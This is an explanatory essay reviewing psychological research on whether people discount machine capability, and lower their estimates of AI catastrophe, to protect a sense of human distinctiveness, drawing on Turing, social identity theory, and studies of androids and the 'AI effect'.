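# Protecting human distinctiveness by discounting machine capability

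## What is the claim that people discount machines to protect human uniqueness?

Some psychologists and commentators attribute doubt about artificial intelligence (AI) to people's wish to feel that humans differ in kind from machines and animals, a feeling called human distinctiveness. They argue that a capable machine makes this feeling harder to keep, so people restore it by deciding that the machine can't really do very much. A bolder version of the claim is that some people put the chance of an AI catastrophe very low to protect this feeling, not because of anything they know about AI.

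The idea is about as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He then discussed the objections he expected. One, which he named "Heads in the Sand", was roughly that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope and believe that there can't be any.

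Turing admitted that few people state this objection so openly, but he thought the feeling behind it affects most people who consider the matter. They like to believe that humans are somehow superior to the rest of creation, and they would prefer this superiority to be necessary, because then humans could never lose their commanding position. He connected the same wish to the popularity of the theological objection, which holds that God gives immortal souls only to humans. He expected the wish to be strong in intellectuals, because they value thinking more than other people do and base more of their belief in human superiority on it.

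Turing's remark about intellectuals is probably the most useful part of the passage because it can be checked. If he was right, the people who most resist the idea that a machine has some ability should be those who stake the most on having that ability themselves. Turing didn't check this. He thought the objection too weak to need refuting and offered its holders consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls. A page later he added, jokingly, that such people would probably take no interest in any criteria for machine thinking. This is a serious charge, because it means that no test result would change their minds. His account of his opponents' motives is at best a hypothesis, since he was campaigning against their view. Robin Gandy, a logician and a friend of Turing, said that Turing had intended the paper less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda".

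Turing also treated two motives as one, the dread of what thinking machines would do and the dislike of no longer being special. Psychologists who study conflict between groups distinguish the two. *Intergroup threat and outgroup attitudes* (2006), a review of that research, lists realistic threat and distinctiveness threat as separate kinds. Applied to machines, realistic threat is perceived danger to jobs, safety, resources or survival, while distinctiveness threat is the sense that a machine's likeness to humans blurs the difference between them. A person who fears for their salary may well have a motive for misjudging AI, but that motive isn't about human uniqueness.

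### Doubt with and without the motive

Turing gave other doubters more credit. Many people told him that a machine would never be kind, fall in love, or enjoy strawberries and cream, and he traced most such claims to induction. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that machines are like that. Turing thought the sample was far too small, and he compared this reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The inference is hasty, but it comes from experience rather than wounded pride.

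Turing treated Ada Lovelace even more kindly. In 1842 she wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing believed that such a machine, with enough storage and speed, might in principle have done more than she allowed. But he agreed with Hartree, a later writer, that the evidence she had did not encourage her to think so, and he added that she was not obliged to claim everything that could be claimed.

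Lovelace's remark is an example of capability skepticism, a low estimate of what machines can or will do, for any reason. Capability discounting is narrower, and means lowering that estimate because machine ability threatens human distinctiveness. For example, a translator might accept a test on 500 documents as proof that a program can sort invoices, but dismiss an equally careful test of literary translation, which she regards as something only a human can do. She may be discounting, or she may know more about translation than about invoices and have noticed something the test left out. She is discounting if she would have rated the program higher given the same evidence and no threat to her idea of what humans are. Nobody can observe this directly, and psychologists dispute how well any experiment can establish it. Even if she is discounting, her estimate of the program may be correct.

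### Why a close rival should bother a group

The psychology behind the claim comes mostly from research on groups of people. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) set out what psychologists now call social identity theory, drawing on a series of experiments. An experimenter sorted people into two groups at random but told them that the sorting reflected a trivial test. Each participant then divided money between pairs of other participants, never themselves, knowing only their code numbers and groups. The members of a group never met, and the two groups had no shared history and no conflicting interests.

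Participants favoured their own group anyway. Fairness influenced them too, but they would accept less for their own group if that left the other group further behind. Billig and Tajfel got the same result in 1973 after telling participants that the grouping was random. Critics suspected that participants were doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. Tajfel and Turner answered that only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis, according to reports after the sessions, and even they did not always act on it.

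Their explanation starts from self-esteem. People want to think well of themselves, and part of their self-image (the part Tajfel and Turner called social identity) comes from the groups they belong to. People judge a group by comparing it with other groups, so they want their own group to be different from its rivals, and better. Not every other group is a rival; a chess club doesn't measure itself against a choir. Tajfel and Turner held that similarity and proximity make another group more comparable, and that the pressure to stand apart rises with comparability. People who apply the theory to machines use this last point to predict that humans will try harder to distinguish themselves from machines as machines become more like them.

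Turner tested the point with 144 male undergraduates, who discussed an issue in teams of three and then rated the teams' work. The arts students, unlike the science students, believed that verbal intelligence mattered for them, and their teams showed more bias towards their own work, as one would expect from Turing's remark about intellectuals. The results on similarity were mixed. Bias was greater against a similar team on some measures, but similar teams set themselves apart more than dissimilar ones only when the experimenter had declared arts students definitely superior in verbal intelligence. When he left the ranking open, similar teams were no more biased than dissimilar teams and sometimes less.

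*Intergroup distinctiveness and differentiation* (2004), a later meta-analysis of 60 tests, found that similarity between groups had no significant overall effect on how sharply people set their own group apart. In studies that measured behaviour, people set their group apart more when the other group was similar, but in studies that measured judgments, they did so more when the groups already seemed distinct. Of the four conditions that Tajfel and Turner had expected to matter, only the strength of a person's identification with the group did so reliably. Strong identifiers set their group apart when the other group was similar, and weak identifiers did not.

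This counts somewhat against the claim about machines, because estimating what a machine can do is a judgment, and on average the defensive reaction did not appear in people's judgments. The claim seems more plausible for people who care a great deal about being human, or being a thinker, than for people in general.

The theory also may not carry over to machines. Tajfel and Turner wrote about groups whose members think of themselves as a group, which a computer program presumably doesn't. Anyone who applies their theory here has to assume that people see machines as a relevant rival on an ability they prize. A program that writes essays might be such a rival, though an adding machine probably never was. Even if people do see a machine as a rival, a threatened group doesn't have to belittle it. The group can accept the rival's success and give more weight to traits on which it still leads,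 a response known as social creativity, without lowering its estimate of the machine.

### How a wish gets into an estimate

Wanting humans to be special can change what people believe about a machine only by affecting how they reason. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, described how this might happen. By a motive she meant any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. Some people want only to be accurate, but others want a particular conclusion, so they search their memories for facts and rules that favour it and build a case without noticing that their search was biased. This is what psychologists usually mean by motivated reasoning. People can reach the conclusion they want only if they can assemble a justification that looks reasonable to them.

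Kunda showed this in her own experiment, in which men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. The men presumably held the same background beliefs about caffeine, but the article did not threaten them, and heavy and light consumers among them did not differ. Among the women, the difference appeared only when the article described the health risks as serious.

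Without a comparison like that, prior belief explains such results about as well as motive does. Smokers who doubt a report on the dangers of smoking may always have thought smoking less dangerous than other people do. Kunda conceded that most studies of how people evaluate unwelcome research were open to this reading, though the few designed to rule it out found much the same pattern. In a later caffeine experiment with Sherman, threatened readers acknowledged a study's strong points but rated them as less strong than other readers did. If people discount machines in the same way, we should expect them to lower their estimates of a machine's ability somewhat, with the most room to do so where the evidence is thin or mixed, rather than flatly deny what it does in front of them.

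Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning that protects one's standing in a valued group. Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, described it as a tendency to credit or dismiss evidence in line with the beliefs that predominate in one's group. For example, white men fear various risks less than women and minorities do. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, proposed that this difference comes largely from white men with hierarchical and individualistic outlooks, who grow skeptical of a danger when an activity central to their identity is attacked as harmful. In their study of 1,800 people, cultural outlook interacted with gender and race in patterns that fitted this explanation. This explanation is the nearest precedent for the claim about AI catastrophe, in which an identity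 is also supposed to produce a low estimate of a danger.

The precedent is an imperfect fit. Kahan's groups disagree with one another, and a member keeps his standing by siding with his own camp. Humanity as a whole has no settled opinion on AI to side with. Being human also can't explain why one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 30%. The explanation has to involve something that differs between them, such as how much each cares about human uniqueness. Kahan's mechanism applies more directly to smaller groups, such as a profession or a political camp, including some in which a high estimate of catastrophe is the respectable opinion. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan noted that even expert scientists sometimes reason towards the conclusions they want, and he warned that people may notice the habit only in those who disagree with them.

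### An estimate that nobody can score in time

A catastrophe estimate is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, often by some date. Most forecasters are corrected by comparing their forecasts with what happens. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days, anyone can check whether it rained on about ten of them. But a catastrophe estimate concerns a single event, and if the disaster happens, it will be too late for the forecaster to benefit from the correction.

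A century without catastrophe would be weak evidence about whose estimate of the risk was better. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of catastrophe this century and another gives 10%. A century without catastrophe had a probability of 0.99 on one view and 0.90 on the other, so its arrival favours the lower estimate by a ratio of 1.1. That should hardly change anyone's mind, and both people would have to wait until 2100 for it. Results therefore do almost nothing to correct an estimate that a motive has pushed down or up. Estimates of ability can be tested sooner, since a prediction that no machine will do a particular task by next year can be checked next year.

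### The claim in three links

Applied to catastrophe estimates, the claim is that distinctiveness threat from a capable machine lowers a person's estimate of what machines can do, which in turn lowers their catastrophe estimate.

Researchers can test whether people feel a threat to human distinctiveness by showing some of them a more humanlike or more capable machine than others see, then asking whether the line between humans and machines now seems less clear. They would have to ask separately about jobs and safety, to avoid confusing this threat with realistic threat, which concerns material harms. People might well feel no threat to distinctiveness, and may instead find the machine amusing, useful or dull.

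To show that a threat to human uniqueness lowers people's estimates of machine ability, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to feel threatened or not, give everyone the same evidence about what a machine can do, and find lower estimates in the threatened group. A survey showing that people who dislike AI also rate it poorly isn't enough, because their low opinion of its ability could cause the dislike. The threat might also raise people's estimates.

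The step from ability to catastrophe is partly arithmetic. Write C for machines reaching a dangerous level of ability and D for disaster. Then

P(D) = P(C) × P(D | C) + P(not C) × P(D | not C)

where P(D | C) is the probability of disaster if machines do reach that level. Take someone who puts P(C) at 50% and P(D | C) at 20%, and who thinks disaster negligible otherwise. Her catastrophe estimate is 10%. If threat pushes her P(C) down to 25%, the estimate falls to 5%, as the claim requires. But another person may put P(C) at 90% and P(D | C) at 1%, because he expects people to keep control of very able machines. His estimate is about 0.9%, lower than hers ever was, and he hasn't discounted the machines at all. So the evidence needed here is that low catastrophe estimates go with low estimates of ability, and that people who revise their view of ability revise their catastrophe estimate along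 with it.

Any of these steps can hold while the others fail. A novelist may feel the threat strongly and still judge the machine's abilities fairly. Another may criticize a program's prose and still think AI very dangerous, because bad prose has little to do with the dangers she has in mind. An engineer who feels no threat may think catastrophe unlikely entirely because he thinks AI is not very capable, and he may have reached that view after years of watching systems break.

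Even if all three steps hold, the effect on the catastrophe estimate may be small. Once a person feels the threat, two steps remain, from the threat to the estimate of ability and from there to the catastrophe estimate. Suppose that at each step, a change of one standard deviation in the cause moves the result by 0.3 standard deviations, and that the threat affects the catastrophe estimate in no other way. A person one standard deviation more threatened than average would then have a catastrophe estimate 0.09 standard deviations lower (0.3 × 0.3). Nobody would notice that difference in an argument, and a small survey would probably miss it.

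## Does a threat to human uniqueness make machines look weaker or more dangerous?

Much of the experimental work on distinctiveness threat from machines uses pictures of robots, because experimenters can then vary how human a machine looks without saying what it can do. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten reported two such studies in *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (2016). They reasoned that a robot which could pass for a person threatens the human group somewhat as an impostor does. In earlier research, gay participants thought that a straight person who claimed to be gay blurred the boundary between the groups. If people guard the boundary between humans and machines in the same way, they should worry most about androids, which are built to look exactly like people.

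### What people made of the pictures

In Ferrari and colleagues' first study, 182 Italian adults each saw pictures of one robot. Some saw a mechanical robot, such as Toshiba's four-legged explorer from the Fukushima nuclear plant. Others saw a humanoid, which has a head, arms and legs but is plainly a machine, or an android. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the robot seemed to lessen the value of human existence, could damage relations between people, could easily serve evil purposes, and would soon control humans. The researchers averaged the four ratings into a score for damage to humans and their identity.

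Androids scored 3.23, humanoids 2.62 and mechanical robots 2.19. The gap between androids and mechanical robots is about 0.74 standard deviations, which is fairly large for an experiment in which people only looked at two photographs. But 4 on this scale meant "neither agree nor disagree", so people who saw an android still disagreed, on average, that it would do damage, though less firmly than people who saw the other robots.

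The researchers also asked how human the robot looked. They estimated that each step from mechanical to humanoid to android added about 0.7 points of perceived damage by making the robot look more human (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.2), and robot type had no reliable effect beyond that. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because how human a robot looks depends almost entirely on which robot the person saw, and one of the three statements about appearance, that the robot looks "too much like a human", already expresses disapproval.

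The second study measured distinctiveness threat itself. Fifty-one psychology students in Trento, 49 of them women, said how much they agreed that each of the three types of robot blurred the boundaries between humans and machines, made the differences seem increasingly flimsy, and left them wondering what the differences were. Mechanical robots scored 1.73 on this measure, humanoids 2.72 and androids 4.47, and perceived damage rose in the same order.

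Ferrari and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect disappears after holding a supposed intermediate step constant. When they held distinctiveness threat constant, the effect of robot type on perceived damage shrank considerably. Its F statistic, which measures how much the robot types differ relative to the noise, fell from 55 to 15. Some of the effect remained, so the threat explained at most part of the worry about androids.

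Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020) repeated this in *I, Robot* with three samples of students at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using new pictures for the last sample. The table shows the average perceived damage in all five samples on the 7-point scale.

| Sample | Mechanical | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari and colleagues, 182 adults, one robot each | 2.19 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
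| Ferrari and colleagues, 51 students | 2.78 | 3.08 | 4.16 |
| Müller and colleagues, 55 students | 2.02 | 2.56 | 4.12 |
| Müller and colleagues, 60 students | 1.97 | 2.60 | 4.03 |
| Müller and colleagues, 67 students | 2.11 | 2.60 | 4.57 |

The order is the same in every sample, but the link with distinctiveness threat was stronger in the Dutch samples than in Trento. In the first Dutch sample, for example, mechanical robots and androids differed by 2.1 points, and distinctiveness threat accounted for all of that difference in the mediation analysis.

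The gap is smallest in the top row, where each person saw only one robot. In the other rows, people saw mechanical robots, humanoids and androids in one sitting and could guess what the experimenter wanted to compare, which probably exaggerated the differences. The averages in those rows are probably also a little high for the general public, because 202 of the 233 students were women, and women in Ferrari's first study expected more damage from robots than men did.

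A harder problem is that participants rated threat and damage in the same questionnaire, with statements that overlap. "The robot seems to lessen the value of human existence" counts as damage here, but it would fit just as well on a scale of distinctiveness threat. Someone who found androids creepy might rate both highly, and threat would then appear to explain damage in the analysis. None of these experiments varied how threatened people felt while showing everyone the same robot.

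### Looks and minds

The claim about artificial intelligence concerns what machines can do, and a language model has no face. So it matters whether people reacted to what the robots seemed able to do or only to their skin and hair.

In the first study, Ferrari and colleagues asked people how much mind the robot seemed to have. They separated experience (fear, pain, pleasure, joy) from agency (planning, self-control, recognizing emotions, morality), as psychologists of mind perception usually do. Participants credited androids with more of both than they did mechanical robots, with agency scores of 3.17 for androids and 2.50 for mechanical robots. So people attributed the most mind to the robots that worried them most. But neither ratings of experience nor ratings of traits that people consider typical of human nature, such as being impulsive or sympathetic, explained the perceived damage.

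In their second and third samples, Müller and colleagues tested whether ratings of mind explained why some robots seemed to blur the human-machine boundary more than others. The ratings explained the difference in one of six comparisons in the second sample, which could easily be chance, and in three of six in the third. Appearance explained it more consistently, in five of six comparisons over the same two samples. Students in the third sample credited mechanical robots with more agency than humanoids (3.44 against 2.99), yet they still thought humanoids blurred the boundary more.

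This makes it harder to apply the robot results to chatbots, though Müller and colleagues suggested explanations that would still allow for an effect of mind. The students may have been unable to imagine that a robot in a photograph really had a mind, or the effect may be real but too weak to detect in samples of this size.

Students who saw more mind in a given type of robot also tended to expect more damage from it. All twelve correlations were positive, ranging from 0.13 to 0.49, and seven were statistically significant.

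### Machines that can disobey

In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) varied the robots' ability instead of their appearance. American participants watched a video of robots performing tasks. Some heard that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands.

They also measured realistic threat (to jobs, resources and safety) separately from identity threat (to human identity and distinctiveness), which is close to distinctiveness threat. The android studies had combined the two. People who had watched the supposedly autonomous robots scored higher on both threats, had more negative attitudes towards robots in general and were more opposed to robotics research.

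Both kinds of threat helped explain the opposition, but realistic threat was often the stronger factor. This makes sense because a robot that can ignore an order to stop is more dangerous than one that can't, regardless of how people feel about human uniqueness. The video changed people's idea of what robots are like and also gave them a good reason to worry. A rise in perceived danger after such a video therefore isn't a sign of bias, and the experiment can't show how much of the rise would remain if people didn't care about being unique.

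*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with AI and many more people. Over four experiments, the researchers described a fictional office assistant named Corion to 2,702 Americans. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on at any time. One day it did so when a breeze cooled the room, then stopped its calculations and read about wind and heat for a long time. In the other version, Corion stayed off until somebody turned it on.

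People in the first experiment believed the description, rating the autonomous Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 and the other's at 12. The autonomous Corion also made people see AI in general as more harmful (for instance, to future generations), but only by 0.28 standard deviations. Autonomy raised perceived harm again in two larger experiments, where it accounted for about 1% and 0.3% of the variation in people's answers. It never changed support for banning advanced AI.

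The effects of sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, were less consistent. When Pauketat and colleagues described Corion as sentient, people perceived more harm from AI in the experiment that varied only sentience, but not in the two larger ones that also varied autonomy. Support for bans rose in one experiment, fell in the next and did not change in the last.

A story about one office assistant completely changed people's minds about how independent the machine was, but hardly changed their sense of the danger from AI. It would be unreasonable to expect one such story to change anyone's view of AI as a whole by much. Still, if estimates of catastrophe respond as weakly to estimates of ability, discounting a machine's ability would not lower them much either.

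Threat again mattered less in an experiment with video. In *When the Source Is Artificial*, Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026) had 138 people watch a short video that was labeled as made by an AI or a human and was either flawless or contained errors. The AI label made people feel worse, but the errors made no detectable difference. If people disliked AI video because it matched human skill, we would expect visible errors to reassure them.

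The researchers then tested what connected the label to a lower intention to use AI tools. The only reliable path ran through negative emotions and then intergroup anxiety, the apprehension people feel about dealing with members of another group. Neither identity threat nor realistic threat was a reliable path on its own. However, with only about 69 people on each side of the comparison, a study would miss an effect of 0.28 standard deviations, the size Pauketat and colleagues found in their first experiment, more often than not. The result gives some reason to doubt that identity threat explains much of the link, but not enough to rule it out.

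### People who believe humans are unique

Experiments like these average over people who may differ widely in how much being human matters to them. Personality questionnaires offer another approach. If distinctiveness threat causes the reactions, they should be strongest in people who most firmly believe that humans differ in kind from machines.

Ferrari and colleagues mention a correlational study of Americans by MacDorman and Entezari that fits this. People who thought of humans and robots as mutually exclusive categories found androids eerier and felt less warmth towards them. However, the students in Trento also completed a Humanity Esteem Scale, and Ferrari and colleagues reported in a footnote that the scores made no difference to any of their findings. This counts slightly against the theory, since the strength of a person's attachment to a group was the only condition that reliably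 mattered in the earlier research on human groups, though 51 students are too few for a good test.

Researchers now often use the Belief in Human Nature and Uniqueness Scale, which Giger and colleagues introduced in 2017 to study attitudes towards robots. It measures how strongly a person believes that machines cannot share human consciousness, morality and emotion. People who score high tend to have more negative attitudes towards robots. A high score need not indicate insecurity, since a philosopher who has concluded after long thought that no machine can be conscious would also score high.

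Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*, reworded this scale to refer to AI and gave it to 296 students in Poland. They also measured discomfort about interacting with AI, worry about AI with human characteristics, and acceptance of generative AI at work. Some of the acceptance statements were about whether the technology would be useful in the student's own job and whether using it raised moral objections.

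Acceptance correlated at −0.56 with discomfort, −0.44 with worry about humanlike AI, and only −0.23 with belief in human uniqueness. Discomfort shared about 32% of its variance with acceptance, while belief in uniqueness shared about 5%. Sikorski and colleagues concluded that the emotional side of contact with AI matters more for acceptance than a sense of human uniqueness does.

Their figures allow a somewhat stronger conclusion. Belief in uniqueness also had a correlation of 0.50 with discomfort, so one can ask whether it predicts anything among students who are equally uncomfortable. The standard formula for a partial correlation gives

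(−0.225 − (−0.562 × 0.495)) / √((1 − 0.562²)(1 − 0.495²)) ≈ 0.07

which is practically zero. Among students with the same level of discomfort, those who believed in human uniqueness accepted AI about as readily as those who didn't.

The belief that humans are special might still put students off using a fluent chatbot indirectly, by making them uneasy about it. But a questionnaire that everyone fills in once can't distinguish this from the reverse, in which uneasy students are drawn to the belief.

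### Alarm pushes the estimate up

These findings count against the claim that a threat to human uniqueness lowers people's catastrophe estimates. In the experiments, people generally judged machines more harmful when they looked more human or acted more independently. In the Polish survey, the students who believed most firmly in human uniqueness were more anxious about AI.

Both reactions could occur in the same person. The earlier calculation included only doubts about machines' ability, through which threat lowered a catastrophe estimate by 0.09 standard deviations. If threat also raised the estimate by 0.2 standard deviations by making machines seem sinister, the net effect would be an increase of 0.11. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the two effects side by side, but the evidence for alarm is better than the evidence in these studies for doubt.

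This research can be used to explain away high estimates of AI catastrophe at least as well as low ones. A critic could say that people who expect AI to destroy humanity are upset at humans no longer being the most intelligent beings on Earth, and have mistaken that feeling for a forecast. The android studies fit this accusation better than the usual one, that people who give low estimates are protecting their sense of human uniqueness. Both accusations are poor arguments against any particular forecast, because people with an embarrassing motive can still have good reasons for their forecast.

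### Harm that isn't extinction

Defenders of the claim might reply that these scales don't measure fear of catastrophe. A person can think that androids cheapen human life, or that AI will ruin illustrators, and still put the chance of human extinction at one in a million. On this view, people who feel threatened see more harm to identity and jobs, while their estimate of the risk of catastrophe stays low or falls.

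The wording of the questions gives this reply some support. Of the four statements about damage in Ferrari and colleagues' study, only the one about robots soon controlling humans comes close to catastrophe, and participants did not have to estimate its probability. Ferrari and colleagues admitted that the scale mixes several fears. Pauketat and colleagues said the same of their own measure, which combines dangers to jobs and human existence with dangers to human uniqueness and values. A statement that AI may harm future generations could mean mass unemployment to one reader and extinction to another.

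But the reply depends on these fears moving separately, and in the data they mostly move together. Ferrari and colleagues reported that the different fears on their scale were highly correlated and that each statement showed a similar pattern. So the androids also made people more willing to consider the idea that robots would soon control humans. In the study by Złotowski and colleagues, the autonomous robots raised fears for safety as well as for identity. It would be odd if people who became more worried about human dignity, jobs, physical safety and robots taking control became less worried about extinction.

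Agreement ratings and extinction estimates could give different results. Agreeing with a statement on a 7-point scale takes little effort, whereas naming a probability of extinction makes most people stop and think, and they may think about quite different things. An experimenter could test this by showing people a threatening machine and then asking for both.

### Feared but incompetent

The other way to defend the claim is to say that people both fear machines and look down on them. These attitudes are compatible, since people fear drunk drivers because drunk people drive badly, and a hospital patient may dread an AI diagnosis because she expects it to be wrong.

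This kind of fear would not reliably lower a catastrophe estimate, however. The woman in the earlier example lowered her estimate from 10% to 5% because feeling threatened led her to put the probability of dangerously capable machines at only 25%. She gave disaster a 20% chance with such machines and almost none without them. If she also fears that people will put incompetent machines in charge of weapons or power grids, she might give disaster a 7% chance even without very capable machines. Her overall estimate would then be back to about 10% (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.07).

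These studies also show little sign of contempt. In the first study by Ferrari and colleagues, participants rated androids higher than mechanical robots on agency, which includes planning and self-control. They also rated the robots on about twenty traits that people don't regard as typical of human nature, including competent, skillful, rational and accurate in reasoning. Participants defending themselves by belittling the androids could have rated them lower on these traits, but the average rating did not differ reliably between types of robot. The list also included insults such as ignorant and shallow, so lower ratings on the compliments could have been offset by higher ratings on the insults, but nothing in the results suggests this.

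Gabbiadini and colleagues pointed to research by McKee and colleagues in which people rated AI as highly competent but disagreed about how warm it was. According to a well-known theory of stereotypes, people tend to envy and watch groups they see as capable but not clearly friendly, and to feel contempt for groups they see as neither capable nor friendly. If this also applies to machines, people who feel threatened by AI are probably taking it seriously.

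None of these studies tests capability discounting, because participants rated a photograph or a character whose abilities the experimenter had stipulated, and so had no evidence of performance to dismiss. Even a person who discounts androids heavily might rate an android above a wheeled robot, because the android looks more capable. Experiments in which people judge a machine's actual work come closer to testing the claim.

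Sikorski and colleagues asked their students whether they believed that generative AI would not surpass human intellectual abilities within their lifetime. Students who doubted that AI would overtake humans also tended to be less worried that it would replace knowledge workers, though the link was weak. This is what one would expect if their doubts were not a defense against feeling threatened. The researchers left the question out of their final scale because it did not fit with the statements about acceptance, and they did not report whether the students who believed most in human uniqueness were also the ones who doubted that AI would overtake them. Their data are in a public repository, so this could be checked.

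## Do people change their idea of what is human when machines advance?

Someone who has watched a machine beat a champion can't easily deny that it won, but they can decide that the game was never an important part of being human. This is called social creativity, and it is an alternative to belittling the rival. Tajfel and Turner illustrated it with an experiment by Lemaine in which groups of children competed to build huts. Groups given poorer materials couldn't build the better hut, so they tended to build other things around their own hut and compare those instead.

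With machines, the process would start from a trait such as reasoning, which people value partly because it has set humans apart. A machine then reasons well enough to blur the difference. People can't leave the human group. Competing doesn't look promising either, because robots will keep acquiring abilities that only humans used to have, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*. But people can still change the comparison by deciding that reasoning matters less to being human or that something else, such as love, matters more.

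Changing one's idea of what is human differs from discounting machine capability. Suppose a woman scores people and machines out of 10 on logic and humour, and averages the two gaps to get the human lead. People get 8 for both, while machines get 6 for logic and 4 for humour, so the lead is 3. Then machines reach 8 for logic, and the lead drops to 2. She can restore it by giving humour three quarters of the weight, since 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3, or by insisting that machines still deserve only a 6 for logic. Only the second is capability discounting. If she changes the weights, she can accept the machines' new score and has less need to discount it.

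### After a machine won at Go

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one (Scientific American, *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*). *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (Cha, Baek and colleagues, 2020) used a Go champion's defeat by an AI to find out which human traits such a defeat threatens. Its preliminary study identified rationality and refinement, which are among the traits that people usually think separate humans from animals.

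The researchers then prompted some participants to compare humans with machines and looked at emotional responsiveness, a trait the machine hadn't threatened. In the first of three studies, these participants were more inclined than a control group to consider the trait uniquely human. In the other two, they were more inclined to consider humans superior to machines in it. A fourth study in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* linked this to the supposed motive. Feeling that humans had lost their distinctiveness in the threatened traits led people to value the alternative ones more.

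The second and third studies come fairly close to capability discounting, because "humans are better than machines at responding emotionally" is partly a claim about machines. But winning at Go doesn't show that a machine can respond emotionally, so participants had no evidence to dismiss, and they were probably right about the machines of the time.

Valuing other human traits more highly may also make the threat easier to bear. Cha, Baek and colleagues (2019) found in a companion experiment, *Combating Identity Threat of Machine*, that people under a strong identity threat from machines did better on intellectual tasks if they had affirmed other human attributes. Affirmation made no such difference under a weak threat. If affirmation relieves the threat, people who respond with social creativity might judge machines more fairly than people who don't, but the experiment measured task performance,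 not opinions of machines.

### The AI effect

*The AI Effect* (Santoro and Monin, 2023) reports the best-known experiments on this question. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that reading about AI advances makes distinctively human traits seem more essential to being human, which they call the AI effect. They began the work after AlphaGo's victories, when they noticed that people discussing such milestones often sounded defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do. Monin told Simmons (2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*) that with each advance, people kept saying it was "just mimicry and pattern matching".

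They drew up a list of 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of them, including using logic and language, communicating, remembering and computing. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, including having a personality, holding beliefs, being moral, feeling love and having a sense of humour. To check the division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. People rated humans as much more capable than AI on the distinctive attributes, but only slightly more capable on the shared ones.

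People rated humans as more capable than machines on all 20 abilities, including doing computations. A pocket calculator computes faster and more accurately than anyone who took the survey, so the rating for computation might be a sign of discounting. But people may have taken "capable" to include understanding the computation, and the survey had no comparison group that felt less threatened.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive human attributes. The effect could have been small, since a simple comparison with 400 people in each group will detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations about four times in five.

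The project included five studies with 5,111 participants. The later studies examined other explanations, including whether thinking of any nonhuman thing in human terms would have the same effect, and whether participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, the researchers only mentioned that AI was advancing, and the distinctive attributes still gained importance.

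These checks make it fairly likely that news of AI changes the ratings, but they don't establish that people felt threatened. An article about AI also invites a comparison with humans, which makes the differences between them easier to think of. Similarly, someone who has just read about bicycles and is asked what is essential to a car will probably think of the engine, without feeling that bicycles threaten the status of cars. Cha and colleagues' fourth study gives some reason to prefer the threat explanation, because it linked the revaluing to a perceived loss of distinctiveness.

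People who had read about AI considered logic and language as essential to being human as other people did, although Santoro and Monin had also expected them to downgrade these attributes, which humans share with AI. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they compared the AI effect to the arrival of pocket calculators, which they said made mental algebra irrelevant to showing true intelligence. Their results fit this comparison badly, since logic didn't lose importance as mental algebra did.

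Santoro and Monin collected these data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely familiar. Many people have since used programs that write jokes and consoling messages, so some of the attributes on the distinctive list may now seem less distinctive. They also wondered whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened by them.

### When agency seems less human

Xu and colleagues found that people gave less importance to a threatened trait. Their three experiments, with 920 Chinese participants, studied agency, which included thinking, planning and communicating. In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, another read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and a third read nothing. The ChatGPT group rated robots' agency at 5.18 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.06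 in the Roomba group.

Participants then rated whether each of seven such abilities was more essential for robots (1) or for humans (7). The average was 4.65 among people who had read about highly capable robots, 5.20 among those who had read about limited ones and 5.01 among those who had read nothing. The group that credited robots with the most agency therefore also saw agency as less distinctively human than the other groups did, which is social creativity without capability discounting.

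But the scale also allows a more mundane explanation. Participants who learn that ChatGPT plans and communicates well may conclude that these abilities are essential to such machines and move their answers towards the robot end, without thinking the abilities any less essential to people. Even in the first group, the average was above the midpoint of 4, so participants on average still considered agency more essential for humans than for robots.

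In the second experiment, people who had read about capable robots scored higher on distinctiveness threat (5.10 against 4.09). In the mediation analysis, this threat accounted for about a fifth of the drop in agency's importance (0.08 of 0.42 points). In the third experiment, the researchers tried to vary the threat directly. Everyone read about advances in robots' agency. Some then read that the robots' behaviour was enough to establish agency similar to humans', while others read that it wasn't, because the mechanisms behind it were fundamentally different. Agency's importance averaged 4.63 in the first group and 4.84 in the second.

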